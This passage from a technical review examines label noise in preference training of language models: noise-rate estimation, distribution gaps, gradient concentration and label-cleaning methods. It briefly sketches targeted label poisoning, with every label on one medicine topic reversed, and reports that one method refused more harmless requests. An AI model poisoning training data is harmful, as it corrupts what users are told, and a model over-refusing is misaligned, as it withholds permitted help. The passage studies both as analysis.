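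The theorem predicts that the average error rate approaches one half almost linearly as noise nears 50%. This follows from symmetry. Flipping 60% of the labels is the same as reversing all of them and then flipping 40%, so the curve above 50% noise mirrors the curve below it.

### Tests on Llama models

Im and Li first checked the theorem on synthetic clusters in 512 dimensions, with γ between 1/8 and 2 and 100 runs per setting. Accuracy stayed level up to higher noise rates when the clusters were tighter or the training set was larger.

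They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona statements, which they chose over HH-RLHF because the labels are cleaner. One set of statements was about wanting to remove safety precautions, and the model's embeddings for the two answers were poorly separated. The other was about being willing to make acausal trades (deals between parties that cannot communicate), and the embeddings were further apart. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points, trained for two epochs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, and averaged the results of ten runs.

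Under all three losses, accuracy on the well-separated behaviour held steady until a higher noise rate, then dropped more steeply towards 50%. Accuracy on the poorly separated behaviour started falling earlier and declined almost linearly. The curves were similar when label errors were concentrated on uncertain cases.

Separation depends on the model as well as the data. Im and Li measured it as the distance between the mean embeddings of the two answers:

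| Model | Removing safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The instruction-tuned model withstood noise best on both behaviours and the 3B model worst. Past a certain distance, more separation brought little further gain.

These tests support the theorem's general picture better than its formula. Im and Li report that embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B have an average cosine of 0.96 with their cluster's mean. This corresponds to a γ of about 22, far above any value in the synthetic tests. The clusters are tight, but they point in nearly the same direction. If the distances in the table are on the same scale as the embedding norms they report, the means are only about 2 degrees apart for the first behaviour and 8 degrees for the second. The difference between the two behaviours would then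 come from the angle rather than γ, and the theorem assumes that the angle is large enough.

### Why "0% flips" is not clean data

Flips added to a public dataset combine with the errors already in it. If a share η₀ of the labels is wrong and an experimenter flips a random share f, the total is

$$\eta = \eta_0(1-f) + (1-\eta_0)f$$

The first term counts wrong labels that stay wrong, and the second counts correct labels that become wrong. The formula holds for any pattern of existing errors, as long as the added flips are random.

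This affects how to read the results of Wu and colleagues, who trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's HH dialogues. They measured how often the policy's implied reward agreed with the labels on test pairs. If 25% of the labels were wrong to begin with, as the estimates that Im and Li cite suggest, the results look like this:

| Flips added | Total noise | Clean pairs that 100 pairs are worth | Measured accuracy | Accuracy if test labels were clean |
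|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25 | 63.6% | 77% |
| 10% | 30% | 16 | 62.3% | 75% |
| 20% | 35% | 9 | 61.3% | 73% |
| 30% | 40% | 4 | 58.5% | 67% |
| 40% | 45% | 1 | 55.2% | 60% |

An experiment that appears to run from no noise to 40% therefore runs from 25% to 45%. Each 10 points of added flips raise the total by only 5, so the damage per added flip looks smaller than it is. The baseline also already includes whatever damage the first 25 points of noise caused.

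The last column corrects for errors in the test set. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, a policy with perfect judgement would score only 75%, and every real difference in accuracy would appear half as large. The measured fall of 8.4 points would then correspond to a real fall of about 17. The correction is rough because the existing errors in HH are probably not all random, but it shows how noisy test labels can make the damage look smaller than it is.

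Wu and colleagues warn that "0% flipped" means the original dataset, not a noise-free one. They infer that the original data contains noise because their noise-resistant loss beat DPO even without added flips. This is weak evidence on its own, since a loss can do better for other reasons, but it agrees with the independent estimates.

### Why studies disagree about the damage

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports much milder losses. The task, Plasma Plan, is to write the steps of an everyday plan. Each of the roughly 60,000 training pairs contained a human-written plan and one by Google's PaLM 2-L, which also labelled the pairs. The policy was the smaller PaLM 2-XS. After DPO, it beat PaLM 2-L's plans on 83.16% of 861 test prompts, with PaLM 2-L as judge. Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels lowered this win rate to 83.04%, 81.53% and 79.56%.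 The first drop is a difference of one prompt. The win rate before DPO was 47.74%, so training with 30% of the labels flipped kept about 90% of the gain.

At the other end, *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) flipped 20% of the labels and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. DPO's win rate fell by 8.7, and that of the paper's own method fell by 2.9. The paper doesn't state whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the original win rate. DPO's win rate with the original labels was 62.8%, so its win rate with the flipped labels would be 54.1% if the drop is in percentage points, or 57.3% if it is a percentage of the original.

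| Study | Policy and data | Measure | No flips added | 20% added | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, HH | Agreement with test labels | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% at 40% |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, HH | Win rate over the dataset's chosen responses | 54.4% | – | 49.0% at 40% |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | PaLM 2-XS, Plasma Plan | Win rate over PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 81.5% | 79.6% at 30% |
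| Ji and Wan | 7B or 8B model, general instructions | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 62.8% | 54.1% or 57.3% | – |

The same 20% of added flips therefore costs anything from 1.6 to 8.7 points.

Several features of the Plasma Plan experiment limit the measured harm from label noise. PaLM 2-L both labels the pairs and judges the results, so the labels contain no hidden noise by the test's standard, and the experiment stays on the flat part of the curve. The pairs also seem easy to tell apart. On new pairs of a human plan and a PaLM 2-L plan, the DPO policy's implied preference matched the label 94% of the time, compared with under 64% in the HH experiment. By Im and Li's account, noise should do little harm with such data. The researchers also used the judge's rating to choose the best of four late checkpoints for each run, which would hide some of the instability that noise causes.

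The larger loss in Ji and Wan's experiment is harder to explain. General instructions are more varied than everyday plans, so each wrong label has fewer similar pairs to offset it. The win rate also started near the middle of its range, where a given loss of quality lowers it by the most points. But Ji and Wan were presenting a rival to DPO, so they had little reason to tune DPO for noisy labels. They also don't report the win rate before preference training, so one can't tell whether flips removed a tenth of DPO's gain or most of it.

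The drop in points that label noise causes in one study can't be assumed to hold for another dataset. The share of the training gain that remains despite the noise is easier to compare across studies, but calculating it requires the starting model's score and an estimate of the noise already in the data.

### Errors that random flips leave out

All of these experiments use errors that average out over similar pairs. Even the noisy scorer, which Gao and colleagues intended to represent a reward model's mistakes, adds a fresh random error to every response, whereas a real reward model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it overrates one confident but false answer, it will probably overrate others like it, so the error is a consistent bias.

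Targeted errors differ even more from random flips. Suppose someone reverses every label on questions about one medicine, and these questions make up 1% of the dataset. The total noise rate is 1%, so the damage curves predict almost no loss. But the noise rate on that topic is 100%, and the policy learns to prefer the wrong answers as strongly as it would have preferred the right ones. A general benchmark with the same mix of topics would barely show the change, because losing every question about the medicine would lower the win rate by at most 1 percentage point.

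Im and Li discuss such cases without testing them. They expect a higher error bound if an adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, because the proof would have to allow for the worst possible choice. If each example has its own probability of a wrong label, they expect the theorem to hold with the average probability, since the total number of flips would still be predictable. That seems right only when the probabilities are unrelated to the examples' content. Otherwise, a group of examples can have mostly wrong labels even when the average probability is low, as with the annotators described earlier who prefer long answers.

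### Small models and automatic judges

The largest policies in these noise experiments had about 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues' policy had less than a tenth of that. Wu and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but they don't report results for it across a range of flip rates. Im and Li's comparison suggests that better models separate the answers more clearly and so tolerate more noise. But a larger model can memorise individual labels more easily, and training for two epochs on one-token answers is a weak test of that risk. We still don't know whether the same noise would do more or less damage to much larger models.

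The judges are another source of error. Gao and colleagues' gold reward model was trained on noisy human labels, so its scores differ somewhat from people's judgements of quality. When the same model labels the training data and evaluates the policy, any bias it has is counted as quality in both steps. If it were biased towards long answers, a policy that learned to write them would score higher.

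*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* checks its judge, PaLM 2-L, against human raters. They agreed on 81.3% of 861 pairs of plans and disagreed on the other 161. The gap between DPO with no flipped labels and DPO with 30% flipped labels is only about 31 prompts, and each result comes from a single training run. Random disagreements between the judge and people would mostly make this gap harder to detect. But if the disagreements come from a bias the judge shares with the labels, the policy could lose quality that human readers would notice without any change in its win rate.

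## Measuring noise and distribution gap before and during training

The harm from additional label errors depends on the share of labels that are already wrong, so practitioners should estimate that share before training. The cheapest way is to have a second annotator relabel a few hundred pairs and count how often the two sets of labels agree.

### Estimating the noise rate

Suppose two annotators label the same pairs independently, and each is wrong with probability $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is $A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$. Solving for the error rate gives

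$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two annotators agree on 73% of the pairs, each is wrong on about 16%. They disagree on the other 27%, and only one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so each annotator is wrong on 13.5% of the pairs this way. On another 2.6%, they agree because both are wrong. Reading the error rate as $1-A$ is correct only if one of the two is a reference that makes no mistakes.

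The distinction matters for a widely repeated kind of noise estimate. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the ROPO paper, compared four sources of labels on TL;DR: the dataset itself, human annotators, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max. Agreement ranged from 57 to 76%, which the paper interpreted as noise of about 25 to 45%. But all four sources can be wrong. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, the formula gives noise of 14 to 31%.

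Under the rule for random flips, the agreement rate $A$ also gives the value of the data, because each noisy pair is worth $(1-2e)^2 = 2A-1$ clean pairs. At 73% agreement, 100 noisy pairs are worth about 46 clean ones.

When the annotators differ in skill, the relation becomes $2A-1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$. One agreement rate can't determine two error rates, but three annotators give three equations, enough to solve for all three error rates. If the first and second agree on 76% of pairs, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 62%, their error rates are about 3%, 22% and 29%.

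A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. With 200 pairs and 73% agreement, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 21%. At 57% agreement, it runs from about 24% to 48%, because the estimate becomes very sensitive to small changes in agreement as agreement nears one half.

The formula also underestimates noise when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are close and half are clear, and annotators are wrong on 40% of the close pairs and none of the clear ones. They agree 76% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 14% when the true rate is 20%. A shared bias can make the underestimate larger. In the earlier example of annotators who favour padded answers, 20% of the labels were wrong, but two such annotators would agree on 85% of pairs, and the formula would put their error rate at 8%. High agreement therefore doesn't rule out bias. Detecting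 a shared bias requires comparing the labels with those of someone who doesn't share it, such as a domain expert.

### Published rates

Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier work:

| Source of labels | Dataset | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | MT-Bench (multi-turn questions) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| | TL;DR | 22% |
| | Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 22–36% |
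| | Anthropic's HH dialogues | about 30% |
| | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| | WebGPT (answers based on web searches) | 35% |
| | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

The table doesn't distinguish rates measured against a reference label from rates of disagreement between fallible labellers. If the range for human annotators measures disagreement between equally accurate people, it corresponds to error rates of 11 to 25%. A similar correction applies when researchers score an AI judge against ordinary human labels. If the judge disagrees with 22% of the labels on TL;DR, and 16% of those labels are wrong, the judge's own error rate is about 9%. These figures therefore don't show that AI judges make more mistakes than people.

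### When disagreement is a difference of taste

Annotators can disagree without either being wrong. If 60% of careful readers prefer a short summary and 40% a detailed one, two randomly chosen readers agree 52% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 40% although nobody has made a mistake. To distinguish slips from differences in taste, one can show annotators the same pair again after they have forgotten it. People who made a slip will often contradict their first answer, whereas people with a settled taste will repeat it. The formula estimates the rate of slips when applied to an annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels.

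Repeated labels aren't available when the annotators are ordinary users who choose between two answers in a chat window. For this setting, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing responses from two different models, one stronger than the other. Let μ be the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win among careful users, and let $q$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin tossing to 1 for full care. The user then picks the stronger model's response with probability

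$$\tfrac12 + q\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

If μ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62% of the time, $q$ is 0.5. Half of that user's labels are then random, and a quarter are wrong.

The labels alone can't determine both a user's attentiveness and μ, the rate at which attentive users prefer the stronger model. Cai and Li give the example of a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time. This user could be fully attentive while attentive users are split 60 to 40, or could be attentive one time in five while all attentive users prefer the stronger model. Attentiveness can be calculated once μ is estimated separately, which Cai and Li suggest doing with a few tens of pairs labelled by experts. An error in μ changes every user's estimated attentiveness by the same factor, so it hardly affects the ranking of users.

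The method works only if the two models differ. In simulations that used a reward model in place of the careful user, selecting users by estimated attentiveness raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model from 60% to 64% at μ = 0.74. Selection made no difference when both responses came from the same model. However, the simulated users all shared one standard of quality. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, and selection would remove that person's preferences from the data.

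### Measuring the distribution gap

Agreement between annotators provides no information about whether the responses suit the policy. For that, the usual measure is the average log-probability per token under the reference model:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Some papers report perplexity, $e^{-\ell}$, instead. The value means little by itself, because a poem is less predictable than a refusal even when the model writes both. The baseline is therefore the model's own samples for the same prompts, drawn at temperature 1 so that they represent its actual distribution. If the samples average −0.5 per token and the chosen responses average −1.3, a chosen response of 200 tokens has a log-probability 160 lower than a typical sample of that length.

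Averages over a dataset can hide a mixture of on-distribution and off-distribution responses. A simple check is to draw eight samples per prompt and count how often the training response scores below all eight. A response from the same distribution would do so one time in nine, or 11%. If it happens 90% of the time, nearly all the responses are off-distribution. Chosen and rejected responses need separate counts, because DPO can push probability onto responses that nobody compared only when the chosen responses alone are off-distribution.

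Zhang and colleagues, who train models that answer questions about images, define a response as on-policy if its total probability under the reference model exceeds a small constant. This definition works poorly for long responses. A 200-token sample from the model itself, with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, has a probability of about $10^{-43}$, so a constant large enough to exclude text from other sources might also exclude the model's own samples. Their filter uses perplexity, which doesn't have this problem, and the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities.

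They also report a "preference strength" score for three sets of pairs, treating a large negative value as a sign of a large gap between the data and the policy. The score averaged −58.5 on human-corrected pairs and was negative for 68% of them. It averaged 12.4 and 45.6 on two sets of pairs that the model generated itself. But 44% of the pairs in the set averaging 45.6 had negative scores, so a negative score doesn't by itself show that a response came from outside the model. The model wrote many of these responses under altered conditions, such as an enlarged crop of the image or added noise. A response can come from the model and still be unlikely under the prompt used in training, so log-probabilities should always be computed with the training prompt.

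Even a properly computed average can be misleading. A 200-token response with 195 tokens at a log-probability of −0.2 and five at −12 averages about −0.5, the same as an ordinary sample, but those five tokens will get much larger updates than the rest. Recording the share of tokens with a probability below 0.001 helps detect such cases. Later tokens also tend to be easier to predict because they have more context, so responses should be compared with samples of similar length.

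Style can account for much of the gap. A different greeting or the use of bullet points lowers the log-probability of an answer even when the model would have produced the same content, while a fluent but false answer may get a high one. Rewriting some responses in the model's own style, without changing their content, shows how much of the gap comes from style.

The hardest case is a good answer that the model rarely writes, such as a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Its log-probability may be as low as that of a garbled answer, yet it may be the most useful response in the dataset. Log-probability measures how far a response is from the policy but not whether it is worth learning, so it is a poor filter without a quality check.

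The measure also shows only whether the policy could have written the training responses. It doesn't test coverage, which is whether the training responses include the kinds of responses the policy writes. To check coverage, one can fine-tune a copy of the model on the training responses and use it to score samples from the policy. If a sample is much less likely under the copy than under the original model, the training data lacks responses of that kind.

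### Watching the run

The margin combines the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so a training log should record the two separately, preferably on held-out pairs. If both fall while the margin grows, likelihood displacement is occurring, and the next step is to read some fresh samples to see which responses became more likely. The log should also include the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference model on fresh samples from the policy, which estimates the KL divergence. This divergence can grow quickly even when the log-probabilities of the training responses hardly change.

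The average margin can also be misleading. It is 1 if every pair has a margin of 1, but also if 80% of pairs have a margin of 2 and 20% have a margin of −3. In the second case, the 20% carry two thirds of the total weight.

Liang and colleagues plotted the margins of clean and flipped pairs after one epoch on Anthropic's HH dialogues. The policy disagreed with the labels much more on flipped pairs, but the difference was smaller with 40% flips than with 20%. The formula for the stopping margin predicts this. If a policy learns only a shared margin, the two groups end up 2.8 apart at 20% noise and 0.8 apart at 40%, so wrong labels are harder to find when a dataset has more of them.

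In practice nobody knows which labels are wrong, but one can estimate memorisation by deliberately flipping some of them. Flipping 1% of the labels raises a noise rate of 20% only to 20.6%. The flipped pairs must be a random sample of the training pairs. If they have an average margin of 1.0 under their flipped labels and the other pairs average 3.2, the midpoint, 2.1, estimates how far the policy has moved towards labels merely because it was trained on them. A midpoint near zero means that the policy has memorised little.

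### Gradient concentration

A few pairs can also dominate the gradient. To measure this, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, define the energy of a pair as the squared length of its gradient, which for DPO is

$$\sigma(-\Delta)^2\,\|\nabla_\theta \Delta\|^2$$

They track the share of a batch's energy that comes from the top 30% of pairs, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, an economic measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squared energy shares. It is 1/B when B pairs have equal energy and 1 when a single pair has all the energy. Its inverse can be read as the effective number of contributing pairs.

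To see how wrong labels affect these measures, take a batch of ten pairs, two of them flipped, and suppose that only the pair weights differ:

| Margin Δ towards the better response | Energy from the top 3 pairs | Concentration index | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 1.39 | 83% | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.43 | 2.3 |

Liu and colleagues prove a general version. If a share η of pairs have margins of −m or lower and the rest have margins of m or higher, the first group's energy is at least $\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,\kappa\, e^{2m}$ times the second's, where κ is the ratio of the two groups' average squared lengths of ∇Δ. If η = 0.2 and κ = 1, the minority has more energy than the majority once m exceeds 0.69, which is half the stopping margin.

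In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained with DPO for three epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs labelled for safety. The gradient was fairly evenly spread at first, but the share from the top 30% and the concentration index rose during training. Meanwhile, the margin and accuracy on validation pairs stagnated or got worse.

This doesn't prove that wrong labels caused the concentration. Correct but difficult pairs also keep a large weight after the policy has learned the easy ones, and three passes over the data give the policy time to memorise them. Energy exaggerates the influence of flipped pairs on the update, because at the stopping margin they have 80% of the energy but only half of the weight.

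When concentration appears helps to identify its cause. At the first step of ordinary DPO, all pairs have the same weight, so any concentration must come from the gradients of the log-probabilities, which tend to be larger for long or off-distribution responses. Concentration that develops later is more likely to come from the weights. Computing a gradient for each pair takes a lot of compute, but the weights can be calculated directly from the logged margins.

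### What CompassDPO does about it

CompassDPO adds two controls that use only the margins and losses of the current batch. The first, directional control, begins after 30% of the training steps. It mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label:

$$(1-w)\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big] + w\big[-\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The mixing weight $w$ is zero for most pairs and largest for those with the most negative margins. Its average over the batch can't exceed 0.3. The push on the margin is $\sigma(-\Delta) - w$, so $w = 1$ has the same effect as flipping the label.

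The other control, magnitude control, limits large losses. It sets a threshold τ at the 70th percentile of the losses in the batch and replaces each loss above τ with $(1-\lambda)\,\text{loss} + \lambda\tau$. Pairs with a larger share of the batch's total excess above τ get a larger λ, and the overall strength rises when more margins are low or negative. Liu and colleagues call this a soft cap that keeps the gradients of hard pairs, but by their formula, in a batch of 16 with a strength of 0.2, a pair with more than 31% of the excess has λ = 1 and loses its own gradient.

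The method was tested with some training labels randomly flipped. The win rate is the share of test prompts for which GPT-4.1 mini rated the policy's response safer than the dataset's chosen response. MD-Judge, a safety classifier, counted unsafe responses.

| Pythia-2.8B | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.2% | – | 73.3% | – |
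| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO beats DPO by 16 points without added flips and by 13 points with 30% flips, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on the added noise. With 30% flips, it keeps 76% of its win-rate gain over the untrained model, about the same as the 74% for Dr. DPO, the loss by Wu and colleagues that gives less weight to badly fitted pairs. DPO keeps 40%, but it had gained only 4 points without added flips, which suggests that the shared learning rate and single epoch didn't suit it.

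On three larger models, with no added flips, CompassDPO's win rates were 12 to 15 points above DPO's but only 1 to 2 points above Dr. DPO's. Differences of 1 to 2 points are weak evidence because Liu and colleagues examined CompassDPO's settings on the same test split they used for the results. In a helpfulness test with Llama-3.2-3B, the win rates were 78.1% for DPO, 80.8% for Dr. DPO and 81.3% for CompassDPO. The larger gain on safety may come partly from more refusals, since CompassDPO refused more harmless requests than DPO did, though fewer than Dr. DPO.

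Magnitude control contributed more than directional control when each ran alone. Removing the high-loss pairs made the model slightly safer but lowered its general benchmark scores and led to more needless refusals, so some of those pairs must have been useful. Without the initial delay, directional control did worse than plain DPO, because early margins don't yet reflect what the policy has learned.

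In a run with Llama-3.2-3B, directional control acted on 1,469 pairs, and a separate reward model disagreed with the labels on 1,328 of them. This supports using the margin to find doubtful labels when errors are random. If the policy and the reward model share a bias, though, they will agree even when both are wrong. Cho and colleagues found that Dr. DPO can do worse than DPO when errors favour long responses, and CompassDPO could fail in the same way.

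### Judging the outcome

Label noise also affects the test set. If a model ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly and a random share η of the test labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\,\eta$$

If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time will score 70%, and a perfect model will score 75%. A score well above 75% means the noise estimate is too high or the label errors follow a pattern the model has learned. This much noise also halves the measured differences in accuracy between models, so detecting a difference takes about four times as many test pairs.

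Relabelling a few hundred test pairs is usually worth the cost. If each annotator is wrong 16% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three annotators is wrong 7% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 3% of the time.

Even when the test labels are accurate, preference accuracy may not predict the quality of the text a policy generates, because it only measures how the policy ranks existing responses. A policy that has moved 90% of its probability to a third, useless response can still rank the two responses in every test pair correctly.

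On the HH dialogues, label noise may lower preference accuracy without lowering win rate. Wu and colleagues found that 40% added flips lowered the preference accuracy of Pythia-2.8B by about 8 points. Liang and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset with DPO, and its win rate over the fine-tuned model it started from was 58.3% without added flips and 59.2% with 40%. They suggest that the starting model had already learned from the preferred responses and had little left to gain. The two studies used different training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. On TL;DR, however, the win rate fell from 73.2% to 46.7%.

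Win rates are noisy too. A judge that errs on 16% of comparisons turns a true win rate of 80% into a measured 70%. Liang and colleagues checked their judge, Qwen-Max, by having people compare ROPO with DPO on 100 prompts. With 20% of labels flipped, ROPO's win rate was 81% in both the Qwen-Max and human evaluations. With 40% flipped, it was 73% in the Qwen-Max evaluation and 80% in the human one. ROPO did better than DPO in every case, but 100 prompts are too few to tell whether its advantage shrank.

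| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss stays near 0.69 | Many random flips, or too low a learning rate | Train on a small set of carefully relabelled pairs with the same settings. If the loss falls, the labels were the problem. |
| Margins grow on training pairs but not on held-out ones | Memorised labels, or held-out pairs of a different kind | Plant random flips. If their margins rise under the false labels, the policy is memorising. |
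| The chosen response's log-probability falls while the margin grows | Very similar responses, or an off-distribution rejected response | Compare the similarity of the two responses with the rejected one's log-probability per token. |
| A few pairs dominate the gradient at the first step | Long responses, or off-distribution ones | Compare pairs of equal length. If the dominance persists, look at their log-probability per token. |
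| A few pairs come to dominate later | Wrong labels, or difficult but correct pairs | Have experts relabel the pairs with the largest weights. |
| Test accuracy levels off near 70% | Noisy test labels, or a weak policy | Relabel a few hundred test pairs with a majority of three or five. |
| Preference accuracy rises but the win rate falls | Probability moving to responses outside the pairs, or a biased judge | Have people compare new samples with old ones. If they also prefer the old ones, the judge isn't to blame. |
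| Responses keep getting longer | Annotators who favour length, or longer answers that really are better | Have experts label pairs whose lengths differ, and compare their choices with the dataset's. |

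## Removing, relabelling and reweighting pairs

Developers who suspect that many labels are wrong can drop the doubtful pairs, swap their labels or give them less weight. Dropping pairs leaves less training data, and swapping introduces an error whenever the original label was correct.

### Size against purity

Under the rule for random flips, N pairs with a noise rate of η are worth about N(1 − 2η)² clean ones. A dataset of 10,000 pairs at 25% noise is therefore worth about 2,500 clean pairs. If a filter keeps 5,000 of them and the noise rate among those is 10%, the value rises to about 3,200. Removing half of a dataset with 25% noise helps only if the noise rate falls below 14.6%, and at 20% noise it must fall below 7.6%. At 40% noise, it only has to fall below 35.9%, so it is easier for a filter to help when the data is very noisy.

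The discarded half in this example contains 2,000 of the 2,500 wrong labels, so 40% of its labels are wrong. Swapping every label in that half would raise its noise rate to 60% and leave the whole dataset at 35% noise, worth only 900 clean pairs. Keeping that half at a quarter of the normal weight would make the dataset worth 3,400 clean pairs, the most that any weighting of the two halves can achieve. This is only slightly better than dropping the half, because labels that are wrong 40% of the time carry little information.

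The rule treats all pairs as equally informative, but real filters select pairs by properties that also affect how much the policy can learn from them. These figures are therefore only a rough guide.

### Confidence filtering

Gao and colleagues tried a filter on the noisy labels in their T5-Large experiments. A reward model scores both responses, and the logistic function turns the gap between the scores into a confidence that the higher-scoring response is better. The filter keeps a pair only if this confidence exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every pair, 0.8 requires a gap of at least 1.39, and 0.99 requires a gap of at least 4.60.

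At 0.8, the filter removed over half the pairs, and the researchers did not replace them. Win rates still improved at every noise rate on both datasets with errors from the stochastic model or the noisy scorer. Most errors from these two sources fall on close pairs, which the filter removes. In the stochastic model at 20% noise on TL;DR, for example, the chance of a wrong label is 18 to 50% for gaps below 1.39 and lower for larger gaps. At 0.99, too little data remained, and win rates fell under all three kinds of noise.

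With random flips, the noise rate among the remaining pairs stayed the same at every filter threshold, because the filter measures the gap between the two responses' scores and does not use the label. A pair with a gap of 3 therefore passes whether its label is correct or flipped. Comparing the same scores with the labels would have exposed every flip.

The test was also idealised, because the filter used the same gold reward model that defined the correct labels and determined the win rates. Anyone with a scorer that accurate could relabel the whole dataset instead. For real use, Gao and colleagues mention other ways to estimate confidence, such as combining several models.

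### Agreement filtering

An agreement filter checks each label against scores that a reward model or language-model judge gives the two responses. If the rejected response scores higher, the developer drops the pair or swaps its label. This can catch randomly flipped labels and errors on close pairs, provided the scoring model makes different mistakes from the annotators.

If the labels are wrong at rate η and the judge at rate e, independently, the noise rate among the pairs on which they agree is

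$$\frac{\eta\,e}{\eta\,e + (1-\eta)(1-e)}$$

For 10,000 pairs at 25% noise, worth 2,500 clean pairs without any filter, this gives:

| Judge's error rate | Pairs kept | Noise among kept pairs | Flagged labels that are wrong | Value if flagged pairs are dropped | Value if their labels are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,000 | 3.6% | 75% | 6,036 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 6,500 | 7.7% | 57% | 4,654 | 3,600 |
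| 30% | 6,000 | 12.5% | 44% | 3,375 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 5,500 | 18.2% | 33% | 2,227 | 400 |

Swapping the label on every disagreement is the same as using the judge's labels alone, whereas dropping the disagreements uses both the judge's labels and the original ones. Swapping is therefore better only when the judge is very accurate. A developer can estimate how many flagged labels are wrong by having experts relabel about a hundred flagged pairs. In this example, swapping is best if more than about 70% are wrong, leaving the data alone is best below about 36%, and dropping is best in between.

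Filtering pairs with a judge that shares the annotators' bias makes that bias worse. In the earlier example, annotators mislabelled 70% of the pairs that set a short, good response against a padded one, and 3.3% of the rest. A judge with the same error rates would lower the overall noise rate from 20% to about 15%. But it would raise the noise rate among the padded pairs from 70% to 84%, because it would remove 70% of their correct labels and only 30% of their wrong ones. DPO's stopping margin on those pairs would go from −0.85 to −1.69, so the policy would learn the bias twice as strongly. Liang and colleagues criticise reliance on teacher models for a related reason, which is that these models can misjudge responses. Their method, ROPO, alternates filtering with training and uses no outside model.

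Agreement filtering can also erase a minority's preferences. Suppose 70% of readers prefer short summaries and 30% prefer detailed ones. A judge that always picks the shorter summary would flag every label from the second group, even though none of them is a mistake. Once the filter drops them, the remaining labels all favour short summaries, so DPO's optimal margin rises from 0.85 to infinity.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

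*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduces PrefCleanBench, the broadest comparison so far, which covers 13 cleaning methods. Two use GPT-4o to judge each pair, then drop the pairs whose label it contradicts or swap their labels. Another two train eight reward models on the dataset itself and drop or swap the pairs with the smallest average reward gap. Four more use six public reward models and drop or swap a pair when a majority, or all six, score the rejected response higher. The remaining five rely on properties of the text, such as the complexity of the prompt.

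For each method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then ran DPO. A separate reward model scored the results. GPT-4o also compared 200 responses with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data, which gives the share of wins and ties in brackets:

| Method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
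| GPT-4o, drop | 6.11 (49.0%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73.0%) | 5.66 (47.0%) |
| Reward gap, drop | 6.33 (68.0%) | 3.89 (68.0%) | 6.48 (66.5%) | 6.53 (63.5%) |
| All six models, drop | 6.28 (61.5%) | 4.05 (63.0%) | 3.27 (52.5%) | 5.21 (52.0%) |
| Majority of six, drop | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65.0%) | 8.48 (77.0%) | 6.83 (75.0%) |
| Majority of six, swap | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55.0%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
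| Complex prompts only | 6.72 (76.0%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78.0%) | 6.52 (55.0%) |

Dropping pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, with gains between 0.14 and 2.16, but the highest win-or-tie rate only on HelpSteer2. The win-or-tie rate is hard to interpret because two equally good models that tie on 20% of prompts would each score 60%. Its standard error is also about 3 points with 200 prompts.

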